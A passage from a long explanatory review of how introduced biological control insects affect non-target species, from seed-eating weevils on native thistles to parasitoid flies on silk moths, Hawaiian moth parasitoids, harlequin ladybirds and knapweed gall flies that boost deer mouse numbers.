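The first weevil appeared on Platte thistle about 21 years after the last of the initial Nebraska releases. People were opening flower heads throughout that period, so inattention cannot explain the delay. Louda did not know the cause. Both reserves were far from dense stands of musk thistle, so the weevil may have needed years to spread and build up, and other introduced insects have shown similar lags. Anyone who monitored Platte thistle for only ten years after the release would have found no damage.

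Dodge (2005) writes in *Ecological Effects of the Biocontrol Insects, Larinus planus and Rhinocyllus conicus* that the US Department of Agriculture has denied new permits to move *R. conicus* between states since Louda and colleagues reported its damage in 1997. Land managers were still redistributing the weevil in 2000.

### From lost seed to a shrinking population

A hypothetical example shows how seed loss can turn growth into decline. Suppose that a thistle flowers once, sets 100 seeds and dies, and that 1.2 percent of the seeds grow into flowering plants. The population growth rate, λ, is then 1.2 per generation. If weevils destroy 30 percent of the seeds and the survival rate of the rest stays the same, λ falls to 0.84. After five generations, 1,000 plants would have become about 2,490 without the weevil and about 420 with it. Any seed loss above about 17 percent would make this population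 decline.

The calculation assumes that 1.2 percent of seeds become adult plants, however many seeds there are. It fails where space for seedlings, rather than the supply of seed, limits the number of plants. If less crowding let 1.7 percent of the remaining 70 seeds become adults, λ would return to about 1.2.

Yellow starthistle, an invasive weed in North America, comes close to that second case. Insects introduced to control it cut its seed production by more than 70 percent, but *Population‐level compensation by an invasive thistle thwarts biological control from seed predators* reports that the population made up for the loss.

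Platte thistle lies between the two extremes. Rose and colleagues compared each year's estimated seed production with the number of new seedlings the following year. They found that the number of seedlings was proportional to seed production raised to the power 0.67, so halving the seed cuts the number of seedlings by about 37 percent. Each seed is more likely to produce a seedling when there are fewer seeds, but this makes up for only part of the loss.

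### The model for Platte thistle

Rose and colleagues put these pieces together in an integral projection model, which predicts next year's plants from the sizes of this year's:

n(y, t+1) = ∫ [p(x, y) + f(x, y)] n(x, t) dx

Here n(x, t) is the number of plants of size x in year t. The term p describes plants that survive without flowering and grow from size x to size y, and f describes the seedlings of size y that a plant of size x produces. The researchers estimated both terms from the tagged plants and dissected flower heads. Once the proportions of plants of each size stop changing, the number of plants is multiplied by λ each year.

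In the model, insects affect only the number of seeds a plant produces. A plant's expected number of seeds is exp(0.37 + 2.02x − 0.02e − 1.96D), where x is the logarithm of its root-crown diameter, e is the number of weevil eggs on it and D is the damage by native insects. Each egg therefore reduces the expected number of seeds by about 2 percent. Leaf damage had no measurable effect on growth, survival or flowering.

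| Insects in the flower heads | λ per year | Predicted stable population in the plots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | About 5,000 |
| Native insects only | 1.05 | About 600 |
| Native insects and the weevil, with eggs spread evenly | Below 1 in every year after 1995 | Up to 95% lower than with native insects only |
| Native insects and the weevil, with eggs clumped as in the field | Below 1 in every year after 1995 | Up to 69% lower than with native insects only |

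The second row is a useful check on the model because the plots held about 500 plants before the weevil arrived. Native insects were already suppressing most of the thistle population's potential growth, so it could withstand little further seed loss to the weevil.

Clumping of eggs reduces the total seed loss because each additional egg on a heavily attacked plant destroys less seed. If two plants of equal size receive 50 eggs each, under the formula they keep 37 percent of the seed they would have set without the weevil. If one plant receives all 100 eggs, the two keep 57 percent between them, because the other plant loses none. A model based on average attack would therefore overstate the harm.

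Rose and colleagues conclude that the weevil can drive Platte thistle extinct. This follows from the λ values, which the model calculates with a fixed chance of establishment for each seed. The stable populations in the table come from a version in which that chance improves as seed becomes scarce. In that version, the thistle declines steeply but persists. Which version is more accurate depends on how seedlings fare at very low densities, and the plots provide few data on this.

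The model also does not match the timing of the decline, since plant numbers fell from 1993 but modelled λ does not drop below 1 until after 1995. For 1995, the egg equation predicts about 5 eggs on an average flowering plant, enough to destroy roughly a tenth of its seed. Something else, possibly weather, probably contributed to the first part of the decline, and the weevil contributed more later. The weevil remains the best explanation for the thistle's failure to recover.

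Weevil attack on Platte thistle then seemed to ease as the plant became scarce, while attack on wavyleaf thistle increased. This may give the last Platte thistles some relief, but it could also harm them in the long run, since a second host can keep weevils on the prairie after the first has declined.

### Had the weevil changed, or its circumstances?

The weevil might have caused the unexpected damage because it had evolved a taste for native thistles since its release. Arnett and Louda tested this in 1998 with wild Nebraska weevils, whose ancestors had lived in North America for about 28 generations. They put two mating pairs into each of 32 cages, along with a branch of Platte thistle and a branch of musk thistle matched for the number and size of flower heads. Half the cages held weevils from musk thistle and half held weevils from Platte thistle.

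The weevils still preferred musk thistle, laying eggs on it in 93 percent of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68 percent. The plant they had come from did not affect how many eggs they laid. In a second experiment, on plants in the field, larvae were heavier after six weeks on musk thistle, although the resulting adults did not differ significantly in weight. On Platte thistle, larvae grew less well if their parents came from musk thistle than if their parents came from Platte thistle, which hints at some adaptation. Arnett and Louda had no weevils from the original European stock for comparison, and the 1960s trials had not included Platte thistle, so they could show that the weevils still preferred musk thistle, but not that the preference was exactly as strong as before.

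Unlike the weevils in the cages, a weevil that reaches the Sand Hills has only native thistles to lay eggs on, because musk thistle does not grow with Platte thistle there. Its preference for musk thistle therefore does not protect the native species. The same could happen wherever the weevil succeeds, because native plants may become its main remaining food as the target disappears. The effect of a nearby target is harder to predict. Russell, Louda and colleagues (2007), in *Variation in Herbivore-Mediated Indirect Effects of an Invasive Plant*, note that in theory a preferred plant can either draw a shared insect away from its neighbours or increase the insect's numbers and the damage to those neighbours.

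Flowering time seems to explain why Platte thistle suffered more than wavyleaf. Weevils lay most of their eggs in late spring, when Platte thistle, like musk thistle, is producing young flower heads. Wavyleaf thistle produces its heads three to four weeks later, after much of the egg-laying is over. Louda points out that wavyleaf was therefore a poor choice as the single native test plant. Modern test lists are longer, but researchers could repeat the error if they rank plants only by how closely related they are to the target.

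### Pitcher's thistle and two other weevils

Pitcher's thistle, a close relative of Platte thistle, grows on dunes around the Great Lakes and is listed as threatened under US law. In *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant*, Louda, Rand and colleagues (2005) assessed the risk from *Rhinocyllus* before it was known to attack Pitcher's thistle in the wild. In the laboratory, the weevil showed no significant preference between Pitcher's thistle and musk thistle. In a garden, it found Pitcher's thistle unaided and completed its development on the plants. The weevil's expected season overlapped with 99 percent of the flower heads in one national park and 78 percent in another.

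Louda and colleagues then assumed that Pitcher's thistle would receive eggs at the same rate as Platte thistle. Their model put λ at 0.9897 a year without the weevil, which means the population halves in about 67 years, and at 0.8686 with it, which means it halves in about 5. Chicago Botanic Garden reports that its researchers later found *Rhinocyllus* on Pitcher's thistle at Indiana Dunes, which confirmed the forecast of attack. The forecast rate of decline is not an observed loss, because it depends on the attack rate borrowed from Platte thistle.

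Another seed-eating weevil, *Larinus planus*, had reached Pitcher's thistle before *R. conicus* did. People accidentally brought it to the eastern United States, and land managers later moved it west to control Canada thistle, a Eurasian weed. Tests in Alberta, published in 1990, had found that it preferred Canada thistle and suggested that it would feed on native species only occasionally. In 1999, near a release site in Colorado, 74 percent of the flower heads of Tracy's thistle, a native species, showed signs of the weevil. Those heads held an average of 1.1 viable seeds, compared with 45.9 in heads without it.

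Colorado could have been an exception, so Dodge and his collaborators surveyed 72 *Larinus* release sites in nine western states between 2001 and 2004. They found *Larinus* on native thistles at 67 percent of the sites where it had established on its target, though on only 4 of the 14 kinds of native thistle in the survey. *Rhinocyllus* was more widespread than they had expected, occurring at 92 percent of the release sites and on all but one of the native kinds. Plants with weevils produced less than half the usual seed. Dodge also kept weevils off some native thistles in Colorado and concluded that the lost seed had reduced the number of seedlings. Even on protected plots, seedlings were too sparse for reduced crowding to have made up the difference.

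Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of a non-native biocontrol weevil, Larinus planus, and other emerging threats*, measured the damage *L. planus* did to Pitcher's thistle at a park in Wisconsin. They then applied that level of damage to 16 years of counts from a Michigan population and 23 years from an Indiana population, both without the weevil. The damage would lower the growth rate by 10 to 12 percent and shorten the projected time to extinction from 24 years to 13 in Michigan and from 8 years to 5 in Indiana. Both populations were already heading for extinction from other causes, and the weevil would hasten their loss.

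Dodge explains that because the *Larinus* weevil had arrived by accident, nobody needed a federal permit to redistribute it, and managers released it in at least six national parks. iBiocontrol's *Canada thistle bud weevil Larinus carlinae*, which uses the insect's current name, lists it as approved in Canada but not in the United States.

The third weevil, *Trichosirocalus horridus*, is also a control agent for musk thistle. Its larvae feed in the growing centre of the rosette, which could kill or weaken a plant before it flowers. Field workers have found the weevil on the native tall thistle in Nebraska, but its effect on native populations is much less certain than that of the two seed-eaters because none of the long-term counts or models described here covers it. Russell, Rose and Louda (2010), in *Seed availability and insect herbivory limit recruitment and adult density*, found that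 a shortage of seed limits the numbers of tall thistle, a weakness it shares with Platte thistle.

### A native thistle that held steady, and the benefit against musk thistle

*Rhinocyllus* does not reduce every thistle population it feeds on. DePrenger-Levin, Grant and Dawson (2010), in *Impacts of the introduced biocontrol agent, Rhinocyllus conicus*, followed a population of *Cirsium ownbeyi*, a rare thistle of Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, for eight years. The weevil damaged seeds throughout the study, yet the population remained stable, with a growth rate (λ) of 1.03. They suggest that the plant's late flowering and small heads limit the harm, and that the weevil stays scarce because little musk thistle grows nearby.

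That last suggestion fits the Nebraska case poorly, because musk thistle was also missing there and the weevil still multiplied on Platte thistle. Flowering time explains both cases better. The study has no counts from before the weevil arrived, so λ might have been well above 1.03 without the weevil. The researchers also warn that large swings between years could still wipe out a local population. The study is still good evidence that a native thistle can withstand regular attack for eight years.

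*Cirsium ownbeyi* was one of 22 native thistles known to host the weevil in 2010, and *No escape* reports 25 or more. Platte thistle is the only one with a long record of plant numbers from before and after the weevil arrived. Louda's team had chosen it for other reasons, not because it was already a notorious case. However, Platte thistle is seed-limited and flowers early, so the average native host is probably less exposed.

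The weevil has a good reputation for controlling its target. Entomologists in Virginia described musk thistle there as successfully controlled by 1975. A seed-eater could plausibly have that effect. *What controls the population dynamics of the invasive thistle Carduus nutans* found that in three populations in France, where musk thistle is native, seed loss to local insects held back population growth more than sheep damage and summer drought combined. But the weevil's success varied with the place and the target. In southern California it did little against Italian thistle, another *Carduus*, probably because the timing of the insect and the plant did not match.

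The evidence for the benefit is of lower quality than the Nebraska evidence for harm. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* summarises a review, led by Kayri Havens, of more than 425 papers on weed control by insects. Fewer than 3 percent of the papers both had a design that could detect a decline in the weed and found a measurable effect. The figure is low mostly because people seldom ran suitable trials, so it does not show that the agents failed. Ranchers may well have gained a good deal from the weevil's effect on musk thistle without anyone measuring that gain as carefully as Louda's team measured the loss of Platte thistle.

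## Field studies of introduced parasitoids and ladybirds

Insects are much harder to follow than thistles, which researchers can tag and count again the next year. A caterpillar lives for a few weeks, often high in a tree, and caterpillar numbers can vary widely between years even without a new enemy. A parasitised caterpillar usually looks healthy until the larva inside it emerges, and dead caterpillars soon disappear. Most native insects were never counted before an agent arrived, and few people would notice if a small brown moth became rare.

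Few records exist even for large insects. The cecropia moth is North America's largest native moth, but Elkinton and Boettner report in *The Effects of Compsilura concinnata, an Introduced Generalist Tachinid, on Non-Target Species* that they found no earlier study of how many of its caterpillars survive. Parry (2009) argues in *Beyond Pandora's Box* that the shortage of measurements has made the debate over introduced parasitoids less clear, and that people have confused how often the parasitoids attack native species with how much harm they do.

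### Three ways to measure attack

One method uses sentinel larvae, which researchers rear indoors so that they know none is parasitised. They put the larvae on plants outdoors for a few days, collect the survivors and wait to see whether a moth or a parasitoid emerges from each. Each group is usually outdoors for only one larval stage, so researchers have to multiply the survival rates for the stages to get overall survival. If a wasp kills 20 percent of the larvae in each of five stages, 33 percent (0.8⁵) survive and 67 percent die. The main weakness is that an unnaturally dense group of larvae may attract parasitoids from the surrounding area.

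A life table divides the deaths at each stage by cause. The causes compete, because a spider may eat a caterpillar that already has a wasp larva inside it. Ecologists therefore estimate a marginal attack rate, the share that one cause would have killed if it had acted alone:

mᵢ = 1 − (1 − q)^(qᵢ/q)

Here q is the share that died from any cause and qᵢ is the share that died from cause i. For example, in one larval stage of a Hawaiian moth, 64.2 percent of the larvae died or disappeared, and one species of wasp emerged from 9.3 percent. By the formula, that wasp's marginal attack rate was 13.8 percent. Ecologists then convert each marginal rate mᵢ to a killing power, kᵢ = −log₁₀(1 − mᵢ), because killing powers can be added across causes and stages.

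Researchers build a quantitative food web by collecting wild caterpillars of every species they can find in one place, rearing them, and recording which parasitoid came from which caterpillar on which plant. The web shows how far introduced species have entered a native community, but not whether any native population is shrinking.

All three methods count deaths, but an enemy can also do harm without killing. *Bugs scaring bugs* (Culshaw-Maurer, Sih and Rosenheim, 2020) cites an analysis of experiments which found that the harmful effects of avoiding predators were, on average, about as large as the effects of being eaten. For example, some parasitoid flies attack less than 3 percent of fire ants, but a single fly can stop hundreds of workers from foraging. A low rate of parasitism is therefore good evidence that a parasitoid kills few hosts, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on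 them.

### Compsilura and the giant silk moths

*Compsilura concinnata* is a European parasitoid fly. US government entomologists released it in 1906 to control the spongy moth, then called the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip forests of leaves. The entomologists knew the fly had a broad diet and regarded this as an advantage. It has since attacked at least 180 species of moths, butterflies and sawflies in North America.

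The fly produces three or four generations a year, but spongy moth caterpillars are present only in early summer, so it needs other hosts every year. Giant silk moths have large caterpillars that feed for up to 60 days in late summer, when few other caterpillars are available. Collectors had noticed these moths becoming rarer in the north-eastern United States during the twentieth century.

Boettner, Elkinton and Boettner (2000), in *Effects of a biological control introduction on three nontarget native species*, tested whether the fly could be responsible. They put 500 newly hatched cecropia caterpillars on 100 black cherry trees in a Massachusetts forest, five to a tree. All died within 40 days, before pupating. To learn what was killing the caterpillars, they also put out three groups of 100 sentinel larvae, one for each of the first three larval stages, and retrieved each group after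 about a week.

| Larval stage | Put out | Recovered for rearing | Share of recovered larvae killed by the fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 54 | 13% |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 27.5% |
| Third | 100 | 40 | 70% |

Multiplying the survival rates gives a combined mortality of 81 percent over the three stages. Mortality over the whole larval period is probably higher, because the fly attacks the last two stages even more heavily, and disease in the laboratory colony prevented the researchers from testing them.

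The 81 percent figure means that, if the other causes of death stayed the same, the fly reduced the number of survivors to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. It is not the share of all caterpillars that the fly killed. About half the sentinel larvae were neither recovered nor seen to die, and predators may have eaten many of them. Few insect populations could withstand such a loss for long. Elkinton and Boettner used old data on pupae from Illinois to calculate how many larvae must survive to keep cecropia numbers steady, and the observed survival was far below that level.

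Cecropia moths still live in Massachusetts, so the attack rate must be lower in some places or years. Density may be one reason, since five caterpillars to a tree is normal soon after the eggs hatch but denser than usual for older larvae. A follow-up trial with the polyphemus moth, another giant silk moth, compared one caterpillar per tree with five. The fly attacked fewer of the single caterpillars, but the rate was still very high, and some groups lost every larva within a week. The fly also has many other hosts, so its numbers need not fall when one silk moth becomes scarce.

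Part of the case against the fly is that other explanations for the decline are weak. Forest spraying with DDT ended in the 1960s, and the moths did not recover. Forest cover in New England increased over the century. Street lights that disrupt mating are common across the country, but the decline was regional. However, the decline is known only from collectors' accounts, so nobody can compare its timing or size with the spread of the fly.

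### The same fly in other places

Results for other silk moths varied. In the same Massachusetts forest, the fly had parasitised 67 percent of 117 promethea moth caterpillars recovered after six or eight days. On Cape Cod, Boettner and colleagues collected 50 caterpillars of the buck moth, which the state lists as threatened, and the fly killed 36 percent. All 50 came from a single egg mass, so the sample is weak evidence about the species as a whole. A larger study on Cape Cod later found less than 10 percent parasitism in buck moths.

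Kellogg, Fink and Brower (2003, *Parasitism of Native Luna Moths*) put luna moth caterpillars in a Virginia forest that the spongy moth had not yet damaged. *Compsilura* attacked up to 62 percent of the caterpillars they recovered in a given stage, but their light-trap counts showed robust silk moth populations in the area. Wasps that parasitise the fly had attacked 47 percent of the flies in one generation and 16 percent in the other. Boettner's team had not seen those wasps in Massachusetts, which could be one reason the two states differed.

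Parry compared four silk moths in Massachusetts and New York. The fly *Compsilura* killed far more promethea and polyphemus caterpillars in Massachusetts than in New York, but had little effect on the buck moth or the orange-striped oakworm in either state. Some other silk moths have declined without any sign of heavy attack by the fly. *Compsilura* is therefore a convincing explanation for the decline of certain moths in southern New England, but not for the loss of silk moths in general.

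The fly *Compsilura* may also have displaced a native competitor, *Lespesia frenchii*. Between 1915 and 1929, entomologists reared more than 300,000 caterpillars in the north-east, and *Lespesia* was the most common parasitoid they found in promethea moths. Decades later, Boettner's team found none in some 2,000 silk moth larvae. Parry still found it in New York, where *Compsilura* attacks fewer promethea moths. In Massachusetts, *Lespesia* was also missing from the eastern tent caterpillar, a common host that *Compsilura* seldom uses. This suggests a general loss of *Lespesia*, perhaps because it had overwintered in silk moths, but nobody has tested this explanation.

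The benefit against the spongy moth is uncertain. In a ten-year study of natural populations, *Compsilura* never killed more than 20 percent of the caterpillars, and it did not kill a larger share when they were abundant. When Elkinton's group created dense populations on small plots, the fly killed more larvae than any other cause and attacked the densest plots hardest. Elkinton and Boettner suspect that flies gathered there from the surrounding forest, which they could not do during an outbreak covering a whole region. The fly has a better record against the browntail moth, another European pest, whose range shrank to a few coastal areas after the introduction.

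### A Hawaiian food web dominated by released wasps

Hawaii has received hundreds of biological control agents. Henneman and Memmott studied the Alakai swamp, a remote and relatively undisturbed site on Kauai, to find out how far these agents had spread into native forest. They collected caterpillars of 58 moth species from 60 plant species and reared them. Of the parasitoids that emerged from native moths, 83 percent belonged to species released for biological control, 14 percent to species that had reached Hawaii by accident, and 3 percent to native species.

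The study showed that agents released against farm pests, all before 1945, had spread deep into native forest. The 83 percent figure is the share of parasitoids that belonged to released species, not the share of moths they killed. If parasitoids killed 10 percent of the caterpillars, released species would have killed about 8 percent. Total parasitism was about 25 percent in several moth species. As with seed loss in thistles, the rate of parasitism alone does not show whether a population is shrinking.

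Pest control offers a rough comparison. Culshaw-Maurer and colleagues cite reviews showing that introduced parasitoids have not controlled pests adequately where they never parasitised more than about a third of them. Parasitism rates for most of the Alakai moths were below that level. However, a loss too small to control a pest could still matter to a rare moth that produces few young.

### Life tables for an ordinary moth

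Kaufman and Wright (2008), in *The impact of exotic parasitoids on populations of a native Hawaiian moth*, measured other causes of death as well as parasitism. They chose *Udea stellata*, a widespread native moth with no reported decline, because most earlier studies had picked species already thought to be at risk. Of the seven parasitoids that attack its caterpillars, two were released deliberately, three arrived by accident and two are of uncertain origin.

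The researchers put 1,975 larvae of all six stages on potted host plants at six sites on three islands and left them there for three days, about the length of one stage. They put another 295 larvae on plants under fine mesh, which kept enemies out. On the open plants 42.1 percent of the larvae disappeared, compared with 7.8 percent under mesh, so predators probably took most of the missing ones. Parasitoids emerged from only 97 of the 1,975 larvae on open plants, and the deliberately released species accounted for just three of those 97 cases.

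The 4.9 percent parasitism rate seems to conflict with a survey of wild caterpillars. In *Parasitism of a Hawaiian Endemic Moth by Invasive and Purposely Introduced Hymenoptera*, Kaufman and Wright (2010) collected 3,531 caterpillars, and 43 percent of those that survived rearing were parasitised. They concluded from the life tables that even such high rates have minimal effect on the population, and they warned against overinterpreting field parasitism.

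The 4.9 percent covers only three days of each caterpillar's life, so summing the killing powers over the whole larval period removes much of the gap.

| Cause of death | Share of larvae, three-day exposures | Killing power, all six stages | Share it would kill alone over all six stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance, mostly predation | 42.1% | 1.77 | 98% |
| Unknown causes during rearing | 16.5% | 0.69 | 79% |
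| All parasitoids | 4.9% | 0.20 | 37% |
| Deliberately released parasitoids only | 0.15% | 0.009 | 2% |

Predation is clearly the largest cause of death, but the effect of parasitism is hard to call minimal, because about 59 percent more caterpillars would survive to pupate if every parasitoid vanished and nothing else changed. The conclusion of minimal effect is much safer for the two deliberately released wasps, whose removal would increase the number of survivors by only about 2 percent. Most of the parasitism came from accidental arrivals, so the life tables are stronger evidence that biological control programmes did not seriously harm this moth than that introduced wasps in general did not.

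The results for *Udea* and the Alakai food web are compatible, even though released species made up 83 percent of the parasitoids in one study and 3 percent in the other. Henneman and Memmott pooled many moths from one forest, and an average over a community can hide large differences between its members. Kaufman and Wright found the two released wasps only at their highest and least disturbed sites, so lowland sites alone would have given a misleading picture of the forests where native species are concentrated.

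Neither study can show what happened when the wasps first arrived, because a moth they had already eliminated could not appear in a food web decades later. *Omiodes*, a group of native leafroller moths, is a more worrying case because most of its species have lost part of their range and some appear to be extinct. *Impacts of invasive parasitoids on declining endemic Hawaiian leafroller moths* reports exposure trials with one surviving species and concludes that the impact of parasitoids varies among sites and species.

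### The koa bug

The koa bug, a native of Hawaii, was for years a standard example of harm from biological control. Hawaiian officials had introduced a fly, *Trichopoda pilipes*, and a wasp, *Trissolcus basalis*, against the southern green stink bug, a crop pest. More than 17 percent of museum specimens of the koa bug collected in the years after the release carried the fly's eggs, but the sample was small and not random.

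Johnson, Follett and colleagues (2005), in *Impacts of biological control and invasive species on a non-target native Hawaiian insect*, measured attack on eggs, young bugs and adults across many habitats. The wasp killed at most 26 percent of the eggs at any site, and it killed eggs only below 500 metres and on one plant species. Predators, mainly introduced spiders and ants, ate up to 87 percent of the eggs. The fly parasitised almost no adults at 21 of 24 sites. In the life tables, egg predators had the largest effect and the released agents had a relatively minor one.

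At the other three sites, where koa bugs were dense, the fly parasitised up to 70 percent of the females and 100 percent of the males. Males suffer most because the fly finds the bugs by the scent that males release to attract others. Johnson and colleagues therefore saw potential for large local effects. The fly might also prevent koa bugs from becoming abundant anywhere for long. If so, low parasitism at the sparse sites would be a poor measure of the fly's importance, because a survey would find few attacks wherever the fly had already reduced the bugs. Counts over several years at the dense sites would help to settle this.

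### A white butterfly and its refuge in the woods

*Cotesia glomerata* is a small European wasp that attacks caterpillars of the cabbage white, a European butterfly and garden pest. It reached North America in the nineteenth century, by most accounts through a government introduction in the 1880s. The mustard white, a native relative of the cabbage white, later disappeared from much of southern New England.

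Benson and colleagues put caterpillars in the field to test whether the wasp could explain this loss. They concluded that it probably could in open meadows, where abundant cabbage whites support many wasps that also attack the native species. The wasp rarely hunts in woodland, so mustard whites that breed there in spring have a refuge. As with the silk moths, the study was done long after the loss and shows a plausible mechanism for it. Meadows also changed over the same century, and nobody recorded parasitism while the butterfly was disappearing.

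A separate study by the same group found little risk to the West Virginia white, another native relative. *Cotesia glomerata* can develop in its caterpillars, but they live in woods in spring and are unlikely to encounter the wasp. The mustard white may now face less parasitism because *Cotesia rubecula*, a closely related wasp that attacks almost nothing except the cabbage white, has replaced *C. glomerata* in parts of New England. This replacement is an early benefit of the shift towards more specialised parasitoids.

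### How much does a failure to find harm prove?

The evidence that the wasp did not attack the West Virginia white is strong. Benson's group knew that the wasp was present nearby and could use the caterpillar as a host, and the wasp's choice of habitat explained why it did not. The *Udea* trials are similarly strong. They recorded 94 attacks on the sentinel larvae by other parasitoids, so they would have revealed frequent attacks by the two released species if these had occurred at those sites and times.

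Researchers can search more cheaply by using photographs that the public posts online. *Istocheta aldrichi*, a parasitoid fly that US entomologists released against the Japanese beetle, glues a white egg to the beetle's back just behind the head. The egg is visible in an ordinary snapshot, so researchers can look for it in thousands of pictures of native beetles. If n independent photographs showed no eggs, the true share of beetles carrying one would probably be below 3/n, or about 0.1 percent for 3,000 photographs.

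Even thousands of photographs without parasitoid eggs are limited evidence that a beetle species escapes attack. A parasitised Japanese beetle buries itself and dies within about a week, so people have less time to photograph it than a healthy one. People also take most of their pictures in gardens and of conspicuous species. A lack of eggs could therefore rule out common attack on a familiar beetle, but it would be weak evidence about a rare beetle in a remote forest.

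A lack of reports is even weaker evidence. Van Lenteren and Bueno found no reported harm from any of the 338 exotic parasitoid species in their survey of Latin America and the Caribbean. But fewer than half of those species are known to have established, and people seldom monitored the early releases.

### The harlequin ladybird

Ladybirds are easier to study than parasitoids because amateurs recognise and record them. The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, comes from eastern Asia and eats large numbers of aphids. US entomologists released it repeatedly from 1916, and it was established by 1988. In Europe, companies sold it during the 1990s for augmentative control, mainly in greenhouses and on crops. It established outdoors anyway, spread across much of the continent and reached Britain by 2004.

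The harlequin ladybird (*Harmonia axyridis*) is a generalist. Besides aphids, it eats scale insects, mites, caterpillars, and the eggs and larvae of other ladybirds. It also feeds on fruit and gathers in houses for the winter. Van Lenteren and Bueno report that it has established in ten Latin American countries, where it helps control aphids. Native ladybirds have reportedly declined in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia since it arrived. It was the only introduced insect predator in their survey with reported non-target effects. The other six countries may have no such reports because native ladybirds were not counted there.

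The best evidence from Europe comes from volunteer records, which Roy and colleagues used in 2012 to compare trends before and after the harlequin ladybird arrived. The two-spot ladybird, once among the most common species, declined by 44 percent in Britain and 30 percent in Belgium over the five years after the harlequin appeared. Most of the other native species they examined also declined. The timing differed between the countries and matched the harlequin's arrival in each, which makes a shared cause such as weather less likely. These figures measure how widely each species occurred, so they cannot be converted directly into a loss of individuals.

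Harlequins readily eat native ladybirds in the laboratory, and prey DNA in the guts of wild harlequins confirms that they also do so outdoors, but competition for aphids may harm the native species more. In Utah, native ladybirds almost vanished from alfalfa fields after another introduced species, the seven-spot ladybird, arrived, and aphids became scarcer too. When the entomologist Edward Evans raised aphid numbers in some plots to their former level, the native ladybirds came back, even though the seven-spot was still there.

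That experiment underlies a more reassuring account of the North American declines. On this view, farms had given native ladybirds an unusual surplus of aphids, and when introduced ladybirds reduced it, the native species returned to the grassland and woodland where they had lived before. Surveys in Missouri support this idea, because native ladybirds remained relatively common in grassland while harlequins dominated the crops.

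The nine-spotted ladybird was once common across North America but had almost disappeared from the north-east by the 1990s, from natural areas as well as farms. Refuge in natural habitats therefore cannot be assumed for every species. The case is weak evidence against the harlequin in particular, because the decline began before the harlequin was widespread and followed the spread of the seven-spot more closely. The dispute over the harlequin depends on what happened in natural areas, where it also occurs. Entomologists have counted ladybirds in crops for decades but have few comparable series from natural areas, and for most native species they have no counts there from the time the harlequin arrived.

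## Experiments on effects that pass through the food web

Even an agent that eats only its target can harm other species indirectly. It can feed predators or parasitoids that then attack more of their other prey. Ecologists call this apparent competition because one species reduces another as a competitor would, although the two share only an enemy. An agent can also use up food that a native insect needs, as the thistle weevil may have done to a picture-wing fly, or destroy a weed that a native animal has come to depend on.

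### Gall flies and deer mice

Spotted knapweed is a Eurasian plant that invades dry grassland in western North America. In the early 1970s, biological control practitioners released two species of gall fly, *Urophora affinis* and *U. quadrifasciata*, to control it. The flies lay their eggs in young flower heads. The plant forms a woody gall around each larva and so produces less seed. In more than 30 years, nobody recorded either fly attacking a native plant.

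The flies greatly reduced the weed's seed production, but knapweed set far more seed than it needed to replace itself, so the stands stayed dense. With plenty of food, the flies became extremely abundant. Their larvae stay in the dry seed heads from September to June. Native deer mice learned to open the heads, and in heavily invaded areas the larvae made up 85 percent of the mice's winter diet.

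Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, compared areas with dense and sparse knapweed at eight sites in western Montana. Each site had three one-hectare plots, one with less than 2 percent knapweed cover and two with more than 20 percent. Every spring from 2001 to 2003, the researchers set 100 live traps on each plot for four days. They tested the mice they caught for antibodies to Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that people usually catch by breathing contaminated dust in enclosed buildings. The virus kills about 37 percent of the people who fall ill.

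In most years the plots with dense knapweed had more than 400 fly larvae per square metre, compared with fewer than 50 on the other plots. In 2002 and 2003 the dense plots also had about twice as many mice and more than three times as many mice with antibodies. In 2001 the number of mice did not differ between the two sets of plots. A drought in spring 2000 had kept many knapweed plants from flowering and reduced the larvae by 70 percent, so the mice had much less of this food the following winter. Knapweed covered about as much ground in 2001 as in the next two years, which suggests that the mice were responding to the larvae rather than to the plant.

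The evidence on the virus is weaker than the evidence on mouse numbers. The difference in the number of antibody-positive mice barely reached statistical significance (P = 0.049), and there was no clear evidence that it varied between years (P = 0.50). If the flies doubled the number of mice without changing the infection rate, the number of positive mice would also double. For that number to triple, the share of mice with antibodies would have to rise by half, and the evidence for such a rise was only suggestive (P = 0.065). The study did not measure human infections. Montana had the second-most human cases per head in the United States, but New Mexico, in a region where spotted knapweed is uncommon, had the most.

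Places with dense knapweed could also suit mice for some other reason. Pearson and Fletcher (2008), in *Mitigating Exotic Impacts*, tested this on four plots near Hamilton, Montana. In May 2000 a helicopter sprayed a randomly chosen half of each plot with a herbicide that kills knapweed. Mouse numbers did not differ between the halves before the spraying, but afterwards the unsprayed halves had nearly twice as many mice on average. By 2001 knapweed cover on the sprayed halves had fallen from 57 percent to less than 1 percent, and they had 7 percent as many fly larvae as the unsprayed halves.

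The researchers followed 1,312 marked mice to find out why the numbers differed. After the spraying, survival averaged about 38 percent lower on the sprayed halves, while breeding did not change. Only 4 percent of the mice crossed between the halves, so the flies seem to have kept more mice alive rather than attracted them from the other half. The herbicide removed the plant along with the flies, so this experiment alone cannot separate their effects. The drought helps separate them, because it reduced the larvae while knapweed cover hardly changed. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the flies roughly doubled the number of mice.

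### From more mice to fewer native seedlings

Deer mice also eat the seeds of native plants, but they avoid knapweed seeds. The flies could therefore have added to the weed's advantage over the native plants they were released to help. *Weed-Biocontrol Insects Reduce Native-Plant Recruitment Through Second-Order Apparent Competition* (Pearson and Callaway 2008) tested this on the same four plots. "Second-order" refers to the extra link in the chain: knapweed feeds the flies, the flies feed the mice, and the mice eat the native seeds.

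The researchers put out cups of seed in wire cages with openings that only small animals could fit through. Mice took 2 to 20 times as much seed from arrowleaf balsamroot, a native wildflower, as from bluebunch wheatgrass, a native grass with smaller seeds. In 2001 mice were scarce, and they took as much seed from the sprayed halves as from the unsprayed ones. In 2002, when mice were more abundant, they took less from the sprayed halves.

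To test whether the lost seeds affected the number of seedlings, Pearson and Callaway scattered 100 seeds of each species in cages open to mice and 100 in cages that kept mice out, then compared the seedling counts.

| Measure | Arrowleaf balsamroot | Bluebunch wheatgrass |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one seed | 8 mg | 2.4 mg |
| Reduction in seedlings that emerged | 52–99% | 0–78% |
| Reduction in seedlings still alive a year later | 90–97% | 33–53% |

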